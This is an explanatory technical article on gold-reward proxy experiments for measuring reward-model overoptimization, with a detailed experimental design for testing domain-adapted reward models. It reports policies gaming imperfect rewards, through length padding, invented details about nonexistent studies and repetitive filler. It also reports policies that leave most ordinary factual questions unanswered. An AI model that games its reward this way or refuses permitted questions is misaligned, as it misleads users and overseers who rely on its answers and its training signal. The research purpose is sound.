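# Gold-reward proxy experiments: testing whether an adapted reward model holds up under optimization

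## What the experiment tests: reward models, domain shift and optimization pressure

Researchers use gold-reward proxy experiments to study what happens when a language model trains against an imperfect score. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well on that reward model. The experiment follows the same procedure, except that a large, fixed reward model, called the gold reward model, makes the comparisons instead of people. Because the gold model can score any response at any time, researchers can track the "true" score alongside the learned one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI introduced the set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and later studies of reward models have reused it many times.

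The method also suits the narrower problem of testing adapted reward models. Preference labels are plentiful for some languages and subjects and missing for others, so researchers try to adapt a reward model from a source domain, which has labels, to a target domain, which does not. If the adaptation succeeds, the reward model ranks target-domain responses more accurately than an unadapted baseline. This accuracy doesn't establish whether a language model optimized against the adapted reward model also writes better responses, or whether it still does under stronger optimization.

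### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers this second answer. The label does not record how strong the preference was, or whether the name or the advice decided it.

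A reward model turns many such choices into a number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. In practice it is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by a single numerical output. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

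Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

over the labelled pairs. A pair in the right order with a lead of 1 costs 0.31, and the same pair in the wrong order costs 1.31, so the gradient pushes preferred responses up and rejected ones down. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing in either formula. The absolute level of a reward therefore has no meaning, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale.

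Researchers usually test a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of preference pairs kept out of training that it ranks correctly.

### Optimizing against the score

The policy is the language model that writes the responses. Best-of-n sampling, the simpler way to optimize it, involves no training at all: draw n responses to a prompt, score them, keep the highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. It normally includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

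$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The second term is the KL divergence. It averages, over responses from the new policy, the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) replaces the penalty with a hard cap, maximizing the proxy score subject to a KL divergence of at most K. Increasing K, n or the number of training steps increases the optimization pressure.

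### Goodhart's law and the long answer

Gao and colleagues quote Goodhart's law in its common form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model measures what people like, and training the policy makes that measure a target. Early on, higher scores and better responses tend to go together. With enough optimization, the easy improvements run out, and the policy can raise its score only by producing what the reward model overrates. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score, given by the reward model, keeps rising while the true score falls.

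Answer length is a common example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are preferred somewhat more often in preference data. A reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimization then magnifies that slight preference. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning raised the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. The answers improved, but a rescaled reward produced equal or larger gains at 1,178 tokens, so the extra length contributed little or nothing to the improvement.

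The severity of the late stage varies a good deal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an agent trained from scratch on Atari games against a frozen reward model. The predicted score climbed while the real game score plummeted. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder result from a gold-reward experiment with a KL penalty. Gold reward levelled off across the experiment instead of collapsing, and in one configuration answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Strictly speaking, a plateau is not overoptimization, but proxy gains past that point are worth just as little.

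### Two shifts with one name

Reward models are most reliable on data similar to their training data. Two quite different processes can make their inputs less similar to it, and both are usually called "distribution shift."

Domain shift is a move to new prompts, a new language or a new field. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, wanted to use preference labels for English questions and answers from Reddit to build a reward model for the same material in Korean, Thai and Chinese, without using labels in those languages. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles.

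Policy-induced shift comes from the optimization itself. The reward model is trained on responses from the initial policy, but as reinforcement learning proceeds, it has to score responses that look less and less like those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data of the same kind does not solve this problem if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited labels, its best fit to the initial policy's responses is generally not its best fit to a later policy's. The two fits are guaranteed to agree only until the policy changes, which in practice means only for the first update.

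Domain shift and policy-induced shift are easier to tell apart by when they arise than by whether prompts or responses have changed. Domain shift is fully present before optimization starts, whereas policy-induced shift starts at zero and grows with optimization pressure. Translating a dataset changes both prompts and responses, but it is still domain shift because no policy has been optimized. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, translated English summarization data into French, Spanish and German. They found that a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when only the prompts were translated and to 65.7% when only the responses were.

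Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put the two into one inequality. They bound the gap between the reward a policy appears to earn and the reward it truly earns by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage factor C. That factor obeys

$$C \le C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}}$$

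where $C_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how far the prompts have moved and $C_{\text{policy}}$ how far the policy has. Each equals 1 when nothing has moved. Take invented numbers: a prompt factor of 3, and a policy factor that climbs from 1 to 10 during training. An adaptation that removed the prompt mismatch entirely would cut the ceiling from 3 to 1 at the outset. By the end of training the ceiling would stand at 10, well above where the unadapted reward model began. This is a bound on the error, not a forecast of it, but it shows how a method can repair the domain shift completely and leave the policy-induced shift untouched.

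### Why target-domain accuracy does not settle the matter

Most evidence for adaptation methods is about accuracy. Wu and Choudhury, for instance, report a rise from 0.621 to 0.661 across their three target languages. That gain is real, but it was measured on a fixed set of pairs, while optimization favors the highest-scoring responses rather than sampling pairs evenly.

For example, suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally likely responses, and a reward model ranks them perfectly except that it puts one mediocre, padded response at the top. It ranks fewer than 0.2% of all possible pairs wrongly, so its held-out accuracy is very high. Although the reward model and its accuracy stay the same, the padded response is selected about 0.4% of the time with best-of-4 sampling and 63% of the time with best-of-1,000.

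Wang and colleagues found something similar with real models, where held-out accuracy did not indicate which problems the optimized policies would develop. They trained one proxy reward model from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family and matched them at an accuracy of 0.798. When asked about studies, laws, novels and companies that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% and 30% for policies trained against the Llama proxy. However, the Llama-proxy policies left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

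Broader comparisons also find that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the resulting policy, though they disagree about how weak. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that more accurate reward models tended to yield better policies, more dependably under best-of-n than under reinforcement learning, but that models of similar accuracy could yield quite different ones. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, optimized four language models against 13 reward models each and found correlations between accuracy and improvement below 0.4, in some settings negative. They attribute this partly to ranking errors that do little harm. If the proxy ranks a worse response above a better one but still scores the worse response below the policy's average, training will generally not make it more probable.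 A version of accuracy that ignores such errors usually correlated better with improvement, though the correlation could still be weak. An adaptation method that mainly corrects these errors will raise accuracy but may improve the policy little. In offline control tasks, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that some reward models fitted the preference labels markedly better than others, but the resulting policies performed about the same.

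Checking a reward model for a known flaw before training is not a reliable safeguard either. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which describes a large reasoning model, reports that length bias frequently reappeared during reinforcement learning, even though the reward models had been corrected for it and evaluated offline. The developers therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the policy began to pad its responses.

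The policy therefore has to be measured at many levels of optimization pressure. Doing this with people is expensive. Gao and colleagues point out that estimating a preference probability well takes many labels, that the effects are often small, and that a curve needs many measurements. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent comparisons. Measuring ten points on a curve for two reward models, with three training runs of each, would take 150,000. The 12 main reinforcement-learning runs of Wang and colleagues required scores on roughly 360,000 responses. A gold reward model can supply that many scores, but it is only a stand-in for human judgement.

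### The experiment in five steps

Applied to domain adaptation, the method runs as follows.

1. Choose a gold reward model and freeze it. Its score counts as the truth from here on. It is normally much larger than the proxies: Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the initial policy on source-domain prompts, and let the gold model label the better one in each pair. The gold model could label the target domain just as easily, but the experimenter withholds those labels from training and keeps them for testing.
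3. Train two proxy reward models on the source labels. One is the plain baseline. The other also gets the adaptation method, which may use unlabelled target-domain text. Everything else stays the same.
4. Optimize the same initial policy on target-domain prompts against each proxy separately, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and raise the pressure in stages.
5. At every stage, score the policy's responses with the gold model. Plot gold reward against pressure, one curve for each proxy.

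The experiment measures the vertical gap between the two curves at equal pressure, which is the adapted proxy's gold reward minus the baseline's. Suppose the gap is positive at low pressure, as one would hope if adaptation improved accuracy. If it stays about the same or widens as pressure rises, the gain survives. If it narrows towards zero, the gain shrinks, as expected when policy-induced shift comes to dominate the errors of both proxies. If the curves cross, the gain reverses, and past that point the unadapted reward model would have been the better one to train against.

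A reversal is plausible because adaptation changes which features the reward model relies on, and a feature that distinguishes the source domain from the target may also have helped to mark down bad responses. A related problem is the central finding of *Reward Bias Substitution*, which reports that correcting a reward model for a single bias, such as length, can redirect optimization pressure towards others. A reversal would hardly show at low pressure, so a comparison that stops at best-of-4, or that runs under a KL penalty strong enough to hold the policy near its starting point, may end too early to show the curves crossing.

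## Building the gold and proxy reward models

The baseline and the adapted proxy should differ only in the adaptation method. Most of the choices that could spoil the comparison are made before optimization begins: the gold model, the size of the proxies, the source of the responses and the rule that turns gold scores into labels.

### The original recipe

Gao and colleagues used an existing OpenAI reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold model. It came from InstructGPT, an early project to make language models follow instructions. Their proxies used the same GPT-3 architecture and had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies, but these ranked pairs barely better than chance and don't appear in the results.

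The gold model labelled each pair of responses from the initial policy by always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, however small the difference in scores. This produced 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 for training and 10,000 held out.

To put the scores on a common scale, Gao and colleagues took the average score each reward model gave the initial policy's responses and subtracted it from all of that model's scores. Every curve then starts at 0, and a positive gold reward means an improvement on the initial policy. They also set the variance of the gold scores to one, so a gold reward of 0.5 is half a standard deviation. Raw scores are much harder to interpret. In the summarization runs of Ackermann and colleagues, for example, a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning had a raw gold score of −8.62, although its summaries beat the reference summaries 59.6% of the time.

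Proxy scores needed a further correction. The training labels treat a response that the gold model favors by 55% to 45% as a certain winner, so they give a proxy no reason to keep its leads modest. The remedy uses soft labels, which record the gold model's probability p that the first response is better, instead of a plain win or loss. If Δ is the proxy's raw lead for the first response, each proxy gets the single factor s that minimizes

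$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\,p \log \sigma(s\Delta) + (1-p)\log \sigma(-s\Delta)\,\big]$$

over a set of validation pairs.

One riddle from the paper shows the finished scale in use: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 sampling picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a sentence about tornadoes and debris. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its gold score −0.34, about a third of a standard deviation below the initial policy's average. (Single prompts are erratic, and at n = 30,000 the gold score was back up to 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.)

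Gao and colleagues made all these adjustments after the experiments had finished. For best-of-n this is harmless, because shifting and stretching the scores leaves the ranking alone. For reinforcement learning they expected little or no effect, since the optimizer they used, Adam, compensates for the scale of the loss. But their main runs had no KL penalty. With a penalty, the scale of the proxy matters:

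$$s\,r - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = s\left(r - \frac{\beta}{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

Doubling a proxy's scores has the same effect as halving the KL penalty coefficient β. If an adaptation method shrinks the scores, as a strong regularizer might, the policy trained on the adapted proxy faces a stronger effective penalty than the policy trained on the baseline. The adapted proxy may then look more robust only because its policy has moved less from its starting point. Experiments with a KL penalty should therefore put both proxies' scores on the same scale before reinforcement learning starts.

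### Later designs and the size gap

Most later experiments keep this setup but change its components. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds it with open models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test a policy that trains against pessimistic versions of the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that steers the policy away from tokens unlike those in the reward model's training data.

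| Study | Gold model | Proxy models | Labelled pairs | Labelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, from InstructGPT | 3M to 3B, GPT-3 architecture | 100,000, with 10% held out | Higher gold score always wins |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B, from AlpacaFarm | 7M, 44M and 1.3B, Pythia | 46,000 | Higher gold score wins, then 0%, 25% or 35% of labels flipped |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13B, Vicuna for dialogue and LLaMA for summaries | 7B, LLaMA | Half of each preference dataset, with 10% held out | Sampled from Bradley-Terry probabilities, plus 30% random mislabelling |
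| Dai and colleagues | 8B, Llama 3 | 774M, 1.1B and 2.7B | 30,000 | Gold model relabels the pairs, with 15% noise in one variant |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 8B, Skywork | 1B to 2.8B, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 | 278,496 | Higher gold score always wins |

In all five designs the gold model is larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues say this gap simulates how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. For much the same reason, Ackermann and colleagues use a small proxy copying a large gold model to represent a large reward model copying people. Without the gap, a proxy trained on enough labels might reproduce the gold model almost exactly, leaving little for a policy to exploit.

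The size gap between the gold and proxy models varies widely across experiments. The gold model is 2 to 2,000 times the size of the proxy in the original experiments, 5 to 1,000 times in the replication, and 3 to 10 times in the work of Dai and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues used a gold model less than twice the size of the proxy, and gold reward still fell while the proxy score rose. They had removed the KL penalty to bring out the most severe overoptimization, and their labels were very noisy. A proxy can therefore fail under optimization even when the size gap is small. A proxy can also be too small to be informative, as with the two that Gao and colleagues discarded because they performed near chance.

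Parameter counts also don't show whether the gold and proxy models started from the same pretrained model, which matters more for adaptation. If they did, they may share blind spots, and Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to people. Shared pretraining could also make a domain shift look milder than it is, if it leads the proxy to represent the target domain the same way the gold model does. Choosing a gold model from a different family is a simple precaution.

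The source of the responses varies too. In the original experiments, the replication and the work of Ackermann and colleagues, the initial policy generates both responses in every pair. Zhang and colleagues and Dai and colleagues instead used the gold model to relabel existing pairs. Relabelling avoids generating new responses, but the existing ones need not resemble what the initial policy generates, so the proxy may have to score unfamiliar responses from the first step of optimization. In an adaptation experiment, this would add a third mismatch to domain shift and policy-induced shift. Relabelling can also make importance weighting impractical, at least in the form that Ackermann and colleagues use, because it requires the probability of every training response under the policy that generated it, and existing datasets rarely include these probabilities.

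### Turning gold scores into labels

The gold model scores both responses in a pair, but the proxy trains on a single preference label. The simplest rule is to label the higher-scoring response as preferred. The alternative is to sample the label from the Bradley-Terry probability that the two gold scores imply. Sampling picks the lower-scoring response about 45% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2, but only rarely when the gap is large.

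Gao and colleagues tried sampling the labels and got noisier results, which is the main argument for the deterministic rule. Under that rule, every label agrees with the gold ranking, so the proxy can learn the ranking from fewer pairs. However, the labels don't record the size of the gold score difference in each pair. Once a proxy ranks the pairs correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, which is why the deterministic recipe needs recalibration afterwards. Sampled labels carry information about the size of each score difference. With enough data and capacity, the proxy that minimizes the expected loss reproduces the gold model's score differences as well as its ranking.

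When preference labels are sampled, the scale of the gold scores affects how often the labels match the gold ranking. If the differences in gold score between paired responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, the labels match the ranking about 73% of the time. Doubling every gold score raises the agreement to about 84%, although the ranking stays the same. Experimenters who sample labels should fix the gold scale first and report how often the labels match the ranking.

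Coste and colleagues added noise more crudely, by flipping a quarter of the labels at random. They point out that perfectly consistent labels are unrealistic because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time. But random flips affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, while people presumably disagree mostly about the close ones, so sampling imitates human disagreement better in that respect. Zhang and colleagues used both sampling and random flips.

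Noise also changes what held-out accuracy means. If a quarter of the held-out labels are wrong, a perfect proxy scores only 75%. It is simpler to add noise only to the training labels. The baseline and the adapted proxy should also train on the same noisy labels. Otherwise, part of the gap between their curves could come from one proxy's training labels having less harmful errors.

### How many pairs a proxy needs

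A proxy that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. Gao and colleagues found that the loss stayed close to that value for proxies of all sizes until they were trained on about 2,000 comparisons. Gold reward after optimization also improved little below that threshold and steadily above it.

They compared three runs and found that the proxies trained on small datasets lacked distinct examples, not training steps as they had first suspected. One pass through 2,000 pairs left the average validation loss at 0.686. Four passes through the same pairs lowered it to 0.684 and did not change the gold score. One pass through 8,000 different pairs, which took as many training steps as the four passes, lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score.

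The figure is uncertain because larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier than small ones, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI. The paper says this may be an artifact of the set-up. Proxies built on newer pretrained models could well need fewer pairs. A short pilot with a few dataset sizes would show where the threshold lies for a particular proxy.

The question matters more with adaptation because some methods effectively discard data. Suppose a source dataset has 50,000 pairs and importance weighting puts nearly all the weight on 1,500 of them. The baseline is far above the threshold, but the adapted proxy may be below it. If so, the adapted proxy's curve would look poor because it had too little data, even if the weights were right.

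### An open replication

Coste and colleagues tested whether a group of proxies resists overoptimization better than one. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from the open Pythia family as the policy and took prompts from AlpacaFarm, an open test bed for learning from feedback. They first trained both the policy and the proxies on 10,000 example answers. The policy then wrote two responses to each instruction, and the gold model labelled them. The proxies trained on these labels for five epochs and reached validation accuracies of 60% to 75%.

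Larger proxies and more data again gave better gold reward, and gold reward again eventually fell under strong optimization. But the experimenters found overoptimization hard to see with clean labels, even with best-of-n at n = 12,500, so they used 25% label noise in the replication to bring it out. Generating and scoring that many responses for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. A clean-label comparison that stops at a modest n may therefore find no downturn for either proxy, in which case it would not show which one would fail first.

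To build an ensemble, they trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. They combined the five scores in three ways. Mean optimization takes the average. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, so a response needs the approval of all five proxies. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

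$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the k scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization showed no overoptimization under best-of-n, with either clean or noisy labels. Mean optimization overoptimized when the labels were noisy, because one proxy that badly overrates a response can still raise the average. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies improved final gold reward over single proxies by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

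Those percentages make the effect sound larger than it was, because a percentage of a gold score depends on where the zero lies. Win rates are easier to interpret. In the noisy setting, the ensembles' selected responses beat those of single proxies on 58% of prompts, where 50% would mean no difference. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for uncertainty weighting.

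Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two conservative methods reduced overoptimization but did not remove it without a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The failures were easy to recognize. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single proxy named the right one and then kept repeating that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines.

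With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble rose about 2.5-fold during reinforcement learning on the mean score, but only by about 20% when the reward included the disagreement penalty. This fits the idea that the policy was finding responses that some proxies overrated and others did not. However, disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the proxies share. Dai and colleagues used ensembles of four and still saw overoptimization, which they attribute to all the members overrating unfamiliar responses. Five proxies trained on the same source domain are likely to miss the same things about the target domain.

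The single proxies differed only in their random seeds, yet only some overoptimized, and the one with the highest validation loss was not among them. If an experimenter trains one baseline and one adapted proxy, a difference between their curves could therefore be due to the seeds alone. Coste and colleagues averaged their single-proxy curves over five seeds, and an adaptation experiment should use at least five for each proxy.

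### Adding a source and a target domain

All five designs draw their labelling and optimization prompts from the same dataset, or from parts of it, so none of them contains a deliberate domain shift. Adding one only requires a stricter division of the data. For example, the source domain could be English and the target Korean, which is one of the transfers that Wu and Choudhury attempted. The table shows which data each proxy may be trained on in that case.

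| Data | Baseline proxy | Adapted proxy | Oracle proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pairs with gold labels | Training | Training | Not used |
| Korean prompts and responses without labels | Not used | Adaptation | Not used |
| Korean pairs with gold labels, first part | Withheld | Withheld | Training |
| Korean pairs with gold labels, second part | Evaluation only | Evaluation only | Evaluation only |
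| Further Korean prompts | Optimization and gold scoring | Optimization and gold scoring | Optimization and gold scoring |

The oracle proxy trains on the labels withheld from the other two. It has the same size and number of training pairs as the baseline, so the two differ only in the domain of their data. The oracle's curve estimates what a proxy of that size could achieve without domain shift, and the gap between the two curves shows how much an adaptation method could improve on the baseline. If the curves nearly coincide, the shift is too mild to test adaptation, and the experimenter needs a more distant target domain.

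The oracle is an upper limit only on what domain adaptation can achieve. It is still subject to policy-induced shift, so a method that also corrects for that shift could outperform it under strong optimization pressure. This would be a real finding, but an experimenter who treats the oracle as an absolute limit might mistake it for a bug.

The oracle's held-out accuracy also checks the gold model. If the gold model scores Korean responses erratically because it saw little Korean in training, no proxy can predict its labels well, and the oracle's accuracy will be close to 50% however much data it has. Low accuracy is therefore a reason to replace the gold model before running anything else. Even if accuracy is high, Korean readers may disagree with the labels, because accuracy only shows that a proxy can learn them.

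Unlabelled target data is easy to produce in this set-up because the initial policy can generate as many responses to Korean prompts as the adaptation method needs. The same policy should also generate the English responses. If a different model generated them, an adapted proxy might learn to correct for the change of model as well as the change of language.

The baseline can also get target-domain information from the model it starts from. Ackermann and colleagues start each proxy from the supervised fine-tuned policy, which has already been trained on example answers. If some of those answers are in Korean, the baseline begins with some exposure to the target domain, and the measured benefit of adaptation may shrink. Starting from such a policy is legitimate and perhaps the realistic choice, but both proxies must start from the same one, and researchers should report what it was trained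 on.

Gold labels can also leak into the adapted proxy through tuning. Dai and colleagues ran a comparison method that holds the proxy score near a threshold. They set that threshold by training policies without it and finding where gold reward began to fall. This is reasonable for a comparison method meant to stop at the right moment, but an adaptation method tuned the same way on Korean gold scores would have used target labels indirectly and could no longer count as working without them. The experimenter should choose its settings using English held-out labels and unlabelled Korean text, and look at the Korean labels only after those settings are final. The zero and unit of the gold scale are an exception, because they affect how the curves look and not how any proxy trains. They should come from the initial policy's responses to the Korean evaluation prompts.

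Dai and colleagues' method keeps the policy among responses that resemble the reward model's training data, but they note that a prompt from outside that data may have no such response. No way of dividing the data solves this problem, and they leave it to further study. It arises with every prompt in the English-to-Korean experiment, because the training data of an English-only baseline contains no Korean responses for the policy to stay close to.

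## Applying optimization pressure and measuring it

The experimenter now has two proxies and one initial policy, and needs to optimize the policy against each proxy with increasing pressure and measure that pressure. Best-of-n sampling allows both with little compute, but only up to a limited pressure. Reinforcement learning can apply much more pressure, but the amount is harder to measure and compare.

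### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

Best-of-n changes no weights, but always choosing the response with the highest proxy score amounts to sampling from a new policy, in which high-scoring responses are more common. This policy has a KL divergence from the initial one, just as a trained policy does.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, gives a way to picture the unit. Suppose someone draws responses until one falls into a favored class, and the initial policy lands in that class with probability p. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of log(1/p), so insisting on the top 1% costs 4.6 nats. Best-of-n is roughly a matter of taking the top 1/n, which suggests log n. The exact value is slightly lower:

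$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive it, let u be the share of the initial policy's responses that score below a given response. Under the initial policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

| n | KL divergence by the formula, in nats | Highest possible win rate over the initial policy, judged by the proxy |
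|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The last column is n/(n+1), the chance that the best of n + 1 draws is among the first n. It already reaches 0.94 at n = 16 and can't exceed 1, so the proxy's win rate is a poor measure of optimization pressure.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, gave the formula in a footnote, and Gao and colleagues took it from that paper. The formula depends on neither the prompt nor the proxy, so an adapted proxy and its baseline have the same nominal KL divergence at the same n. The drawback is that KL divergence grows only logarithmically with n, so each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many responses, and 15 nats would take nearly nine million per prompt.

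### Why the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation treats u as continuous, so it assumes that no single response has a probability above zero. This assumption fails for language models, sometimes badly. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL divergence and can be far too high.

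Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-4 picks the worse output only when all four draws produce it, which happens one time in 16. The true KL divergence is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes, because always giving the better output only doubles its probability. The formula, however, gives 5.91 at n = 1,000.

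The size of the error depends on how often the n draws repeat themselves. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a billion, that bound is a negligible 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. At n = 60,000 it is 7 nats, which is too large to be much use, though the actual error may be small. The formula is therefore fairly safe for long, open-ended answers, but Beirami and colleagues found it already loose at about n = 20 for prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

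They also offer a better estimate, which uses the initial policy's probability ε for the response that best-of-n selected:

$$\begin{aligned} d_n(\varepsilon) ={}& (1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big) \\ &+ \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon} \end{aligned}$$

For the two-output model at n = 4, this gives 0.50, much closer to the true 0.46. The experimenter averages it over many selected responses. The average never fell below the true value in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but the claim that it never does is still a conjecture. Recent theoretical papers, such as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), treat the old formula as a bound.

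This matters for adaptation because the true divergence depends on which responses a proxy scores highly. Suppose that, on some prompt, the baseline gives its top score to a stock reply with a probability of 5%, while the adapted proxy's top-scoring responses are all very rare. At n = 1,000, the baseline's policy has diverged by log 20, or 3.0 nats, and the adapted proxy's policy by nearly 5.9. Labelling the axis with n avoids implying that the two have moved equally far.

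### One pool of responses for every n

Plotting a gold-reward curve requires the average gold score of the selected response at many values of n. One can estimate this average by repeatedly drawing n responses and recording the gold score of the one the proxy scores highest, but this wastes most of the responses. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, derives a better estimator, which Gao et al. and Coste et al. both used.

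Draw one pool of N responses to a prompt, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and sort them from the proxy's least favorite to its most favorite. Now consider every possible group of n responses from the pool. The response ranked i wins a group when the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ such groups out of $\binom{N}{n}$. Writing $g_i$ for the gold score of the response ranked i, the average over all groups is

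$$\hat{R}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i$$

The estimate is unbiased because each group is itself a fair draw of n responses. Here is an invented pool of five, in which the proxy's favorite is a bad response:

| Proxy rank | Gold score | Weight, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
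| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 (highest) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Estimated gold reward** | | **0.00** | **0.22** | **0.18** | **0.02** | **−0.20** |

Five responses produce a whole curve, including its downturn. A pool of 1,000 responses contains about 41 billion different groups of four, compared with 250 if each group were drawn separately.

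The pool is especially convenient for comparing proxies because the gold model scores each response only once. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that testing further reward models then requires no more gold scores. With 500 Korean prompts and 1,000 responses to each, the experimenter needs 500,000 gold scores and can test the baseline, the adapted proxy and the oracle on identical responses. Differences between the curves then come from how the proxies rank the responses, not from chance differences in which responses were sampled.

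When n is close to N, the estimate for each prompt depends on only a handful of responses, and at n = N on just one, so the right-hand end of the curve needs many prompts or a pool much larger than the largest n. All the points also share the same responses, so their errors are correlated, and the curve can look smooth even when it is imprecise. Resampling whole prompts gives more realistic error bars than treating the points as independent.

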